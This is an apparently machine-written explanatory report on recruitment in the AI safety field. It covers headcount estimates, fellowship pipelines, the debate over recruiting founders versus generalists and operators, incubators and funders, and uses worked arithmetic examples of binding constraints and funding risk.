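# Whom AI safety should recruit besides startup founders, and whether it is short of money or people

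## The jobs in AI safety, the routes into them, and what a binding constraint is

AI safety is research, policy and organisational work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of AI systems. It is a small field that has grown quickly. A few dozen people worked in it full time in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice. It also steers people into AI safety, so it has an interest in the claim that recruiting works. Much of the other evidence on hiring comes from organisations in a similar position.)

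AI safety organisations disagree about whom to recruit next. Some want more founders, often the kind who start technology companies in Silicon Valley. Others want managers and operators, senior researchers, mathematicians, people who know how governments or computer security work, or people outside the United States and Britain. They also disagree about the underlying question of whether the field is short of money or short of people to spend it on.

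### Kinds of work and employers

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists career paths in technical research, governance and policy, field-building, security and hardware. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, adds grantmaking, operations and leadership.

Technical researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, how to understand a model's internal workings (interpretability), how to test for dangerous abilities (evaluations) and how to limit the damage a misbehaving model could do (control). Security specialists protect models and the computers they run on from theft and tampering. Policy staff write memos, advise agencies, lobby, or draft a company's internal rules. Operators keep an organisation running by handling work such as contracts, payroll and hiring.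 Field-builders recruit, train, place or connect people for the field as a whole. Grantmakers find and evaluate projects and decide which to fund. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that there are only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide.

The employers are just as varied. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have safety teams. The main labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments hire through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research do technical work, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI do policy research, and some university groups do both. Other organisations supply these employers with people or money. MATS runs a research fellowship, BlueDot Impact teaches courses, Kairos supports student groups, and Coefficient Giving is the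 field's largest funder.

### How many people work in the field

80,000 Hours takes its recent totals from two counts by Stephen McAleese. He estimated about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, of whom 300 did technical work, and about 1,100 in September 2025, with 600 on the technical side and 500 on the non-technical. (In full-time equivalents, two people working half time count as one.)

He built the 2025 figure from a spreadsheet of organisations, which he found partly with an AI research tool. He guessed each one's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list had 645 people at 70 organisations, including a few at places that had since closed, and the non-technical list had 489 people at 45 organisations. The technical count includes the staff of MATS (20 people) and Constellation (18), a Berkeley organisation that runs workspace and fellowships, so not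 all of the 600 technical people are researchers.

Readers reported both overcounting and undercounting in the spreadsheet. It listed Apart Research, a small non-profit, twice. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, compared with 30 in the spreadsheet. An academic objected that many university researchers work on AI safety without using the name or belonging to an AI safety organisation, and expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting.

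That objection explains most of the gap between McAleese's total and the larger ones. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cites McAleese's 1,100 but says it may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "a few thousand", as does 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026). Neither shows how 80,000 Hours arrived at that figure, and because both come from the same organisation, they count as one estimate. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, gave an earlier estimate of 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

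Nobody seems to have published a proper count for 2026. Zurek looked for one in April without success and listed it among the things the field ought to publish. At McAleese's growth rates (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for non-technical), his total would reach a little under 1,400 by autumn 2026. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. A reasonable estimate is that organisations with AI safety in their job adverts employ between one and two thousand people, and that a wider circle of academics, officials and company staff brings the total to several thousand.

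### Course, fellowship, first job

People who want to do AI safety research usually begin with an introductory course, and BlueDot Impact is the best-known provider. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If McAleese's figure of 1,100 people in the field were right, almost all of them would be BlueDot alumni, which seems unlikely. Either the field is much larger than 1,100 or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would leave out, and probably both are true.

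The next step is a research fellowship, a paid programme, usually of several months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement, for example, offers ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profits. Frontier labs also run their own programmes, such as OpenAI's pilot fellowship for outside researchers, which began in September 2026 and ends in February 2027. Fellowships publish lists of projects and mentors, and applicants spend much of their effort reading them. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes going through many mentor pages and projects, mostly without success so far. People whom the paid programmes turn down can try a part-time one, such as SPAR or AI Safety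 Camp, and then apply again.

After the fellowship, people take a junior post at a lab, a non-profit or a government institute, or start a PhD. People going into policy have a similar route through politics or economics degrees, campaign work and fellowships such as those run by Horizon or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Generalists have few programmes of any kind. Formal credentials matter less than one might expect. Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website, require neither a PhD nor earlier publications.

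Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, which both run fellowships, estimated about 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 other fellows. So the programmes train more people in a year than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the competition for jobs, because some fellows do two programmes, some return to a degree, and some take jobs that McAleese would not have counted. Even so, the field would have to more than double in a year to employ them all, and hiring managers mostly ask for more experience than a new fellow has.

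Getting a place is hard too. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's own figures, which were unpublished when she cited them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide for organisers, says that each fellowship rejects hundreds and sometimes thousands of people. Because the same people apply to many programmes, the share who get into at least one can be higher than 3%. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, and a strong applicant does much better than that and a weak one worse.

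Low acceptance rates are also weak evidence of how well the programmes choose. Zurek notes that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later performance, and that staff with thousands of forms to read can give each one very little time. She expects the programmes to lose many good people more or less at random. Yet many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, evidently because their organisers think too few applicants are suitable. They could be wrong about that, given how unreliable the selection is.

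### Connectors, iterators, amplifiers, and the founder from Silicon Valley

The word "researcher" covers people with quite different skills. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts about whom they wanted to hire, and identified three types.

A connector thinks conceptually, links theory to experiment and creates research agendas. Connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb many competing ideas. MATS named Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as examples. An iterator runs experiments on existing agendas, gets results quickly and uses them to choose the next experiment. MATS's main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic. An amplifier makes other people more productive. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do best at running projects, managing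 people and explaining things. The types overlap more as people gain experience, and MATS did not intend them as strict categories.

Demand for iterators and connectors varied by employer. Safety teams at frontier labs had long backlogs of experiments and wanted experienced iterators who could write very good code. Small research organisations also wanted iterators, but had little use for another connector because most had formed around one connector who wanted a team to pursue their ideas. Academics valued connectors more than the labs did.

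MATS trains mostly iterators, so its finding that employers want them is convenient for MATS. The interviews also predate the AI agents that now write most of the leading labs' code, which may well have changed how useful iterators are. Regardless of demand, iterators are also easier to identify. MATS argued that publication counts and timed coding tests can identify them, whereas nobody has a formula for finding connectors. A reader with experience of such tests replied that they measure a narrow skill and reward speed over quality, and MATS largely agreed. A programme with thousands of applications to sort will still tend to admit the kind of person a test can rank.

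The Silicon Valley founder profile describes someone selected for starting companies fast, raising venture capital and tolerating high risk. Venture investors can accept the failure of most companies they back because one very large success pays for the rest, so they look for people who will take long odds and act before they are sure. They have no reason to test whether a founder can supervise research, wait out a slow government process or tell a useful safety project from a useless one. The connector who starts a small research group to pursue an idea is also a founder, but was selected in an entirely different way. Zurek suspects that the kind of founder investors look for is rare in AI safety because people who devote their careers to reducing risk probably don't much like taking risks themselves.

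### What a binding constraint is

A field's binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it now, while more of the other inputs would add little. The claim that AI safety is "constrained" by founders, mentors or money is useful when it means that the input named is the binding constraint.

A hypothetical research team has a budget of $3 million a year and two mentors, each of whom can supervise four juniors. Each person, mentor or junior, costs $200,000 a year, so the budget would pay for 15 people. But the two mentors can supervise only eight juniors, which limits the team to 10 people and leaves $1 million unspent.

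Write *m* for the number of mentors. The budget allows 15 people and supervision allows 5*m* (each mentor plus four juniors), and the team can grow only to the smaller of the two:

team size = min(15, 5*m*)

With *m* = 2 the answer is 10. A donor who gave this team another million dollars would change nothing, and a thousand more applications from juniors would change nothing either. A third mentor would add five people, the mentor and four juniors whom the team could already afford. That brings it to 15 and spends the whole budget. After that, money binds: a fourth mentor who wanted to join would find no salary waiting. (Going from 15 to 20 takes both a fourth mentor and another $1 million.)

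The example holds salaries fixed, but real salaries vary. Suppose the only available third mentor works at a technology company and will not leave for less than $600,000. The idle million covers that salary and two juniors, which brings the team to 13. The team was short of people at a salary of $200,000, but it could partly relieve the shortage by paying more. Someone who says that AI safety lacks senior researchers may mean that they do not exist or that nobody offers enough to attract them, and the two problems call for different remedies.

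The constraint also differs between organisations and shifts as they grow. In the MATS interviews, groups of fewer than ten people were generally short of money but had enough management skill among their founders. As they approached twenty people, they came to strongly need amplifiers. Any claim about what "the field" lacks is therefore an average over many teams with different needs.

AI safety employers can struggle to hire for years even when many people apply, so a large number of applicants doesn't show that suitable people are plentiful. Some jobs attract hundreds of applications, as 80,000 Hours describes, but only a small fraction of the applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers.

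### Zurek's review of the hiring evidence

Zurek made the broadest attempt to identify which constraints bind where. In late April 2026 she gathered all the posts and documents she could find from roughly the previous three years on hiring needs and talent pipelines, and added five interviews with senior operations staff and some informal conversations. She concluded that the field has a strong supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. She found that the supply of policy people is weaker, and that there is little evidence on what policy employers need. In her view, operators and field-builders who know the field deeply are hard to find, especially senior operators, and there are too few grantmakers. She had only an intuition that the field needs more leaders, and she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information.

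She acknowledges weaknesses in her account. She had been around AI safety for four months when she published. Many of her sources discuss "research" without saying whether they mean technical research or legal and policy work. The most comprehensive public account of hiring in governance dated from 2023. A few people had written most of what she read, with Coefficient Giving's grantmakers dominating the part on grantmaking and MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd dominating the rest. Because MATS trains researchers, it will know more about the demand for researchers than about the demand for lobbyists. She found almost nothing public about hiring at policy organisations, about foundations other than Coefficient Giving, or about whether incubators struggle to find promising founders.

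Part of the review is already out of date. Zurek cited a prediction market that gave Anthropic an 84% chance of going public before the end of March 2027, and she expected the listing to bring more money to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, according to a passing mention in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Zurek's conclusions remain a good guide to what employers have said in public, though they have said little about policy and founding.

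### How to compare talent pools

A talent pool is a group of people who share a background and whom recruiters can reach in similar ways, such as academic mathematicians or former civil servants. Recruiters choosing between pools have to ask how big each one is, what skills its members have, how much context they would need, what they would cost, how soon they would be useful, what difference recruiting them would make, and where they would end up.

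The useful size of a talent pool is the number of people a recruiter can find and persuade. Zurek wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement she came from. A commenter called this astounding, since the environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who do that kind of work. Zurek replied that such people exist but share no job title or professional network through which an employer could find them.

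Skill is what someone can do on arrival. For some government posts it includes qualifications that no training programme can supply, such as citizenship or a security clearance. Context is the working knowledge of AI risks, organisations and debates that employers expect beyond professional skill. An accountant at a large organisation needs hardly any, while a field-builder who decides which people to train, or who advises donors, needs a lot. Zurek doubts that anyone can pick up that much from a reading group.

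Cost includes training and supervision as well as salary. The stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow come to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals, travel and the programme's own staff. In the invented team, each junior takes up a quarter of a mentor's capacity, which is worth more than the junior's salary while mentors are the binding constraint. Time to usefulness runs from first contact to the first work that an employer would have paid for. A newcomer who takes a course, misses one round of fellowships, gets into the next and then looks for a job can easily take a year, which is a long time when the technology changes from month to month.

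Counterfactual impact, the difference a recruit makes compared with what would have happened otherwise, is the hardest of these to measure. 80,000 Hours attempts an estimate for BlueDot. If the courses made each of the 1,000 or so alumni now in the field 10 percentage points more likely to enter it, BlueDot would deserve credit for about 100 careers. The 10-point figure is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it, so 2 points would give 20 careers and 50 points would give 500. The same problem affects admissions. As Zurek observes, a programme that takes people with little prior commitment to AI safety will probably see more of them leave, but it makes a bigger difference with each one who stays, because committed applicants might have entered the field anyway.

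Finally, recruits may go to a non-profit, a government institute, a frontier lab's safety team, or an AI job unrelated to safety. A pool that looks cheap and skilled is worth less if most of its members end up in jobs unrelated to safety. Data on where recruits go are patchy. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni, but over 200 of the profiles come from MATS and only 11 from IAPS. It also does not establish how many alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years after their fellowship.

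## The case for founders, and the objections to it

The fullest argument for recruiting more founders is *AI safety undervalues founders*, which Ryan Kidd of MATS posted in November 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Kidd argues that the field gives founders and field-builders too little credit compared with researchers and prolific writers. He thinks this drives would-be founders away, and that their absence limits how fast the field can grow.

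Kidd described the post as "hot takes" with less support than he would like, and said he had written it with ChatGPT. He declared a conflict of interest, because he runs the kind of organisation he wants people to admire more. New organisations would also give MATS's fellows more places to work.

### Kidd's argument

His first reason is that a founder who starts a research group or a training programme recruits, trains and employs many people, while a researcher adds only one person's output. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, but by his figures the number of researchers at work was rising by only 25% a year, which gives about a sixfold increase over that period. Tenfold growth needs 33% a year, and hundredfold growth needs 78%.

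Applications to MATS were rising faster than that. Kidd put the growth in mentor applications at 50% a year on LessWrong and 120% in the EA Forum copy of *AI safety undervalues founders*, which also gives a figure of 80% for fellow applications. On either figure, more people want to mentor and to learn than the field has places for. That is a reason to add places, but existing organisations could add them too. One critic replied that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger should join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take on plenty of people. Kidd thought a great founder would do more by starting something new.

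Another commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that an ordinary hire adds only the difference between them and the next-best applicant, whereas without the founder the organisation and all its jobs might not exist. This is a good argument when nobody else would have started a similar organisation. It is much weaker for a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability lab, which a third commenter feared would result from Kidd's advice to new founders (join an incubator, circulate a pitch, ask for feedback).

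Kidd's second reason is that the people who worry most about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, and such people seldom win over investors or release a first product quickly. A field that attracts them will therefore be short of founders unless it seeks founders out. Zurek suspected the same, but neither has data on it.

The third reason is status and pay. Kidd wrote that researchers often have more of both than founders, and better access to offices and advisers. He blamed this on the field's origins among academics and software engineers, who admired original ideas more than the ability to organise people. He also complained that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. As evidence that research has higher status, he pointed out that many successful founders hold research-heavy jobs. But they may have succeeded because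 they were good researchers, in which case the field is right to reward research skill. A MATS mentor whom other commenters call Neel also doubted that founders lack status, since founding an organisation already seemed to him fairly high status, at least once it had some momentum.

Kidd also thought the timing was good because public concern was growing and venture investors had backed several AI security startups that year. If safety-minded founders didn't use this money and attention, he thought, people with worse ideas would. He asked podcasts to interview more founders, career advisers to treat founding as a standard path, and funders to invite proposals for new organisations. Coefficient Giving invited such proposals in 2026 through Project Tailwind, a call for founders.

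### Hobbhahn's case in 2023

Two years earlier, Marius Hobbhahn had made a different argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), that talent was going unused. He had just started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and was turning away applicants he thought the field should employ. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every available place. The low figure counted those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate and that, as a new founder, he was biased.

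He thought little would be lost even if more than half the new organisations closed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work and could take what they had learned elsewhere. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. The founders would not need a great research agenda at first, since they could replicate or extend other people's work until they had ideas of their own.

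Hobbhahn also wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he thought existing organisations could not manage. At that pace it would have grown about thirtyfold in three years, but McAleese's counts did not quite triple between 2022 and 2025. The complaint about unused talent is still plausible, at least for junior researchers, given how many fellows now finish programmes each year. It is a reason to want more employers, but it is little evidence on whether their founders should resemble those of Silicon Valley. Hobbhahn suspected that few people had both the skills to build an organisation and the technical judgement to steer its research.

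### Founding without a market

Kidd's most persistent critic, who had long experience of choosing grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, objected that the market does not correct safety organisations. A company with no customers eventually closes, but a charity can carry on with useless research for as long as a donor funds it. The critic argued that the leaders of safety organisations therefore need their own understanding of the strategic situation, which they get by working on the field's central problems. The critic wanted founders to show that understanding by publishing, or else to spend a substantial period under a mentor who had done so. In the critic's experience, the founders of the best organisations had also written a lot, although this was not a great predictor.

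Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that funders, the frontier labs and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area take the market's place, and that the labs largely control that prestige. On this view, a founder with no independent view is likely to build whatever funders and the labs happen to like. The commenter had more trust in "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and set up a team because they cannot do it all themselves.

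Coefficient Giving wants more founders, but it agrees that feedback is missing. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Tailwind applicants warn that a non-profit can't use rising revenue to judge whether its work is succeeding, and that even a company's revenue may not track its effect on safety.

Kidd conceded that founders of research organisations should be strong researchers and should often lead the papers. But he denied that testing an idea thoroughly means publishing research or writing on forums, and he thought that field-building, advocacy and product companies did not need founders with research skills. He also thought that founding, like research, is best learned by doing.

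Neel was more cautious and recommended founding only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and often never find out which were wrong. He thought most attempts to found interpretability organisations looked doomed. He was happy for newcomers to join a co-founder who knew AI safety, but struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced founder. Apollo may be an exception. When someone asked about it, the only person named was its chief operating officer, who had joined shortly after it began and whose experience seemed to lie outside AI safety.

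The remaining disagreement is about organisations that do not do research, and the objection applies to some of these more than others. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, December 2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, listed gaps that Coefficient Giving wanted somebody to fill. One was software to help companies detect and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers can test such software by attacking it, so a good security engineer with a modest grasp of AI strategy could probably build it. Another was advocacy in countries that the field has neglected. An advocate would need to understand the arguments much better, because they can persuade everyone they meet to support a policy that turns out to be harmful.

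### How much risk a founder should take

A commenter called Cleo objected to the idea that AI safety needs people who are more willing to take risks. Venture investors can back risk-takers because they cannot lose more than their stake, but there is no such limit on the harm a safety organisation can do.

Suppose two founders each need $1 million. The cautious one has a 50% chance of producing something worth $4 million and a 50% chance of producing nothing. The bold one has a 10% chance of producing something worth $40 million, a 10% chance of doing $40 million of damage to other people, and an 80% chance of producing nothing. For simplicity, suppose an investor collects all the value a project creates. A charitable funder counts the same value as a public benefit, but also subtracts the damage.

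| | Investor's average gain | Charitable funder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious founder | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bold founder | $3 million | −$1 million |

The bold founder's successes are worth $4 million on average (10% of $40 million). After subtracting the $1 million stake, the investor gains $3 million on average. The charitable funder must also subtract $4 million of average damage, so it loses $1 million on average. The investor therefore backs the bold founder, while the charitable funder should back the cautious one, even though neither dislikes risk as such.

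The result depends on the chance of damage. If that chance is *p* and everything else stays the same, the charitable funder's average gain from the bold founder, in millions of dollars, is

3 − 40*p*

which beats the cautious founder's $1 million whenever *p* is below 5%.

In effect, Kidd answered Cleo that *p* is small. He argued that so much money and effort already goes into making AI more capable that one more startup can hardly make things much worse, with exceptions such as a new frontier company or a toxic advocacy group. Elsewhere in the thread, Kidd said he knew of only two startups to come out of AI safety that sell training material to AI developers, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. That is a little over 1%, and at that rate the bold founder is clearly the better choice.

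But this count leaves out the largest cases. The critic's first examples of founders in AI safety were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize. Hobbhahn had also cited OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's former name) and became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. If the damage in the example were $400 million instead of $40 million, the bold founder would be the better choice only when *p* was below half a per cent, a rate that Kidd's own two cases would exceed. People in the field disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer. Still, an average over 150 mostly small organisations is a poor guide to a risk that comes mainly from a few enormous ones.

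Mechanize shows how a smaller company can drift into speeding up AI. Former staff of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, founded it in 2025. It builds reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a developer trains a model by rewarding success. Hobbhahn had argued that an organisation with less than about $50 million could do little to speed up AI because it could not train a model near the frontier. But a company can also speed up AI by selling environments to the labs that train those models. Kidd's critic expected many more such companies, because selling environments had only recently become very profitable, and thought they were the default result of urging young people to start something "in AI safety".

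One commenter considered building safety-related environments a poor use of a very well-informed person's time, but still thought the environments did more good than harm. They can train models to lie less and respect security rules, which gives people more time to catch more serious problems. This defence applies to environments built for safety, but not to a company that sells whatever makes models more capable.

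The same worry applies to founders' ability to bring other people into the field. From 2018 to 2020, one commenter helped recruit at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who began with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later left an unrelated job for one at OpenAI making models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But a recruiter spends little time with each person and has little idea what they will do for the rest of their career.

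Having more independent founders also raises the chance that one of them starts a harmful project. If twenty people consider the same doubtful project and nineteen decide it would do harm, the most optimistic one starts it anyway. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Cleo cited it as a reason a funder can't treat safety startups like an investor's portfolio.

### What incubators and funders look for

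Incubators give new founders some mix of money, advice, introductions and co-founders. Kidd recommended Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and the Constellation Incubator because they understand AI safety. He noted that Y Combinator, the best-known incubator in Silicon Valley, had also funded several AI security and interpretability startups. More incubators have opened since. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discussed Surplus, his new incubator for software projects.

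Kidd valued the introductions at least as much as the money. He wrote that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. He said founders benefit from access to the shared offices where grantmakers and other influential people spend their time. If he is right, incubators can do the most for capable people who don't yet have connections, but only if they admit such people.

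Few results are available. Kidd credited Halcyon Futures with helping to launch seven organisations: Goodfire, AIUC, Lucid Computing, Transluce, Seismic, AVERI and Fathom. He did not say how many projects it had backed without success, and he gave no results for the other three incubators. His critic was far more pessimistic about the seven and proposed a bet, with a panel to judge them after five years. Launches are a poor measure of an incubator's success because some founders would have started without its help. Comparing the founders it accepted with applicants it narrowly rejected would better show how much it contributed.

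Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for "philanthropic founders" who care more about solving large problems than about making large profits. Coefficient Giving wants them to be ambitious, move quickly, prioritise ruthlessly and build good teams, which are traits a venture investor would recognise. But experience of founding or scaling something is only one of seven backgrounds that particularly interest it. The others include machine learning research, building security-critical systems, auditing, and a record of spotting talent.

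Initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million fund 9 to 18 months of developing an idea, close to what Hobbhahn had asked for. Later grants range from $2 million to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving advises applicants to talk first to people already working on the problem, and will consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation instead of a new organisation. This partly answers the complaint about fifth evaluations companies.

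### The backgrounds of successful founders

Kidd's own examples of founders of leading AI safety organisations mostly don't fit the Silicon Valley profile, which suggests that the profile doesn't predict success in the field. He named eight successful founders in research-heavy roles: Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Marius Hobbhahn, Owain Evans, Ben Garfinkel and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kidd himself is a former quantum physicist who left academia, as he recounts in BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. His examples of good field-building founders were people who had already done field-building, including himself, with a student effective altruism group.

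Coefficient Giving's largest grants follow the same pattern. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its 2026 post announcing Tailwind, reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant was the funder's largest for AI safety to date. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. Both men were already well known for their research.

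These examples are weak evidence about what causes success. Kidd chose his eight names to show that the field rewards researchers, so they are not a fair sample of its founders. Funders also give researchers more chances, and nobody has listed the researchers whose organisations failed. Some companies founded by people with business experience may do very well in the next few years. The examples do show that founders can succeed without the venture-style profile. For a research organisation, a record of good research is a better criterion for choosing founders, because funders can inspect it and Kidd and his critics agree that it matters. For security products or incident reporting, experience of building similar things seems more relevant than either a research record or willingness to take risks.

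### Whether founders are scarce

Zurek's review found no systematic data showing a shortage of founders, and funders have mostly offered testimony. lukeprog wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. Coefficient Giving had so begun to define projects itself and headhunt people to lead them. He is well placed to know what applications arrive, but he was also advertising for recruiters to do the headhunting.

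The same facts could mean that the field lacks people to find founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that most of the unspent money is unspent because too few people can vet projects and headhunt founders. A funder with too few staff will find few founders even if there are many.

*Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a small test in late 2026, when organisers recruited for a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who wanted to found AI safety organisations. The first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. After several days of hard recruiting, the organisers had filled 30 places and were rejecting people they considered talented. Would-be founders evidently exist and respond to direct approaches, although the organisers were judging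 their own recruits, and signing up for two weeks takes much less commitment than running an organisation. Tailwind will be a much larger test. Coefficient Giving said when it opened that it did not know how much interest to expect, and the number of good proposals it turns down will be better evidence about the supply of founders than anything yet published.

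## The case for generalists and experienced operators

Once a founder has a grant and a plan, someone has to hire staff, run programmes and keep projects on schedule. People in AI safety call anyone who does this a generalist, and some employers find generalists harder to recruit than researchers. Topaz, a co-founder of Kairos, and colleagues made this case in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (13 April 2026). Their definition covers programme managers, field-builders, operators, chiefs of staff, communications staff and even founders. It also includes grantmakers, whose scarcity is the subject of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

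They argued that the field is now limited most by a shortage of generalists, because it has more good technical and policy ideas than people who can carry them out. They did not claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. If they are right about the shortage, the additional money that many people expect will go unspent until someone can run the projects it is meant to fund.

### Seven programmes and 300 fellows

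Topaz and colleagues compare about 20 programmes for researchers, with 2,000 or more fellows expected in 2026, to about seven programmes for everyone else, with some 300 fellows. Tarbell trains journalists and Frame trains communicators. Horizon and Talos prepare people for policy work in the United States and the European Union, Catalyze and Seldon help entrepreneurs, and Pathfinder supports students who run university groups.

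These totals are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. By the same post's estimate, a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so both kinds of work have about the same number of trainees per existing job. Stronger evidence is that none of the seven programmes mainly teaches people to run a fellowship or manage an organisation. Pathfinder comes closest, but most of its fellows intend to become researchers. Topaz and colleagues estimated that Pathfinder and a few places at Astra, another fellowship, together lead to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

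Their evidence from hiring is more direct. They wrote that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often draw hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements are strong mission alignment (sharing the aim of reducing AI risk), good knowledge of the field, and general competence.

Topaz and colleagues based the post on two years of running training programmes, the organisations' hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They named no employers because they had not asked permission to disclose the results of hiring rounds. According to a footnote, the non-research jobs were mainly ones that needed more context than a BlueDot course provides. The range of 0 to 5 therefore describes the jobs that outsiders would find hardest to get, and doesn't show that every operations job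 is hard to fill. The post also announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that Kairos and Constellation were about to run, so both organisations stood to gain if readers agreed with the post.

80,000 Hours gives one named example. A round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when IAPS advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied. BlueDot's announcement of a May 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, repeats the contrast between dozens of qualified applicants and a few, but it cites two recent analyses and has no hiring data of its own, so it adds little evidence.

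Capable people might avoid these jobs for several reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, the median field-building job pays less than the median technical one and impresses employers outside AI safety less. Would-be generalists also lack the series of courses and fellowships that researchers have. They typically run a student group and then hope for a job offer. Topaz and colleagues wrote that employers won't give an untested junior an important operational role, and juniors have nowhere else to prove themselves. A few years ago they could have started a project, but the field now has more institutions to coordinate with, which deters people who lack connections.

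### Why a programme manager needs more context than an accountant

Topaz and colleagues divided operations work into "hard ops" and "soft ops" to explain why hundreds of people might apply for a job that none of them can do. Hard ops covers finance, law, human resources and similar specialisms, where an experienced professional can usually start without knowing anything about AI safety. Soft ops covers managing programmes or talent, and general roles in which the employee decides what to do next.

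The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of work have different standards. Accounting rules are the same at a safety organisation as at a hospital, and an auditor can find mistakes. A programme manager may have to choose which researchers to invite to a workshop, which applicants to admit, or which of two struggling projects to help for a week. Someone who can't tell an important research question from a fashionable one may choose the wrong people, and an audit won't catch that mistake even if the event runs smoothly.

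But context can be learned, and an invented hiring round shows how much turns on whether the employer is prepared to teach it. Suppose that 300 people apply. A fifth of them are competent enough, half of those share the mission, and a tenth of those already know the field:

300 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 3

Only three people qualify, in the middle of the range that Topaz and colleagues reported. If the employer drops the last requirement and teaches the context instead, 30 people qualify. So the same applications can look like a shortage or a surplus, depending on how long it takes a competent outsider to learn what the job requires.

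### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that experience and context are both in short supply. Employers therefore often have to choose which to do without. A junior who has run a university AI safety group has context and commitment but may never have managed anyone. Someone with fifteen years in operations has managed many people but may not know why anyone worries about losing control of AI.

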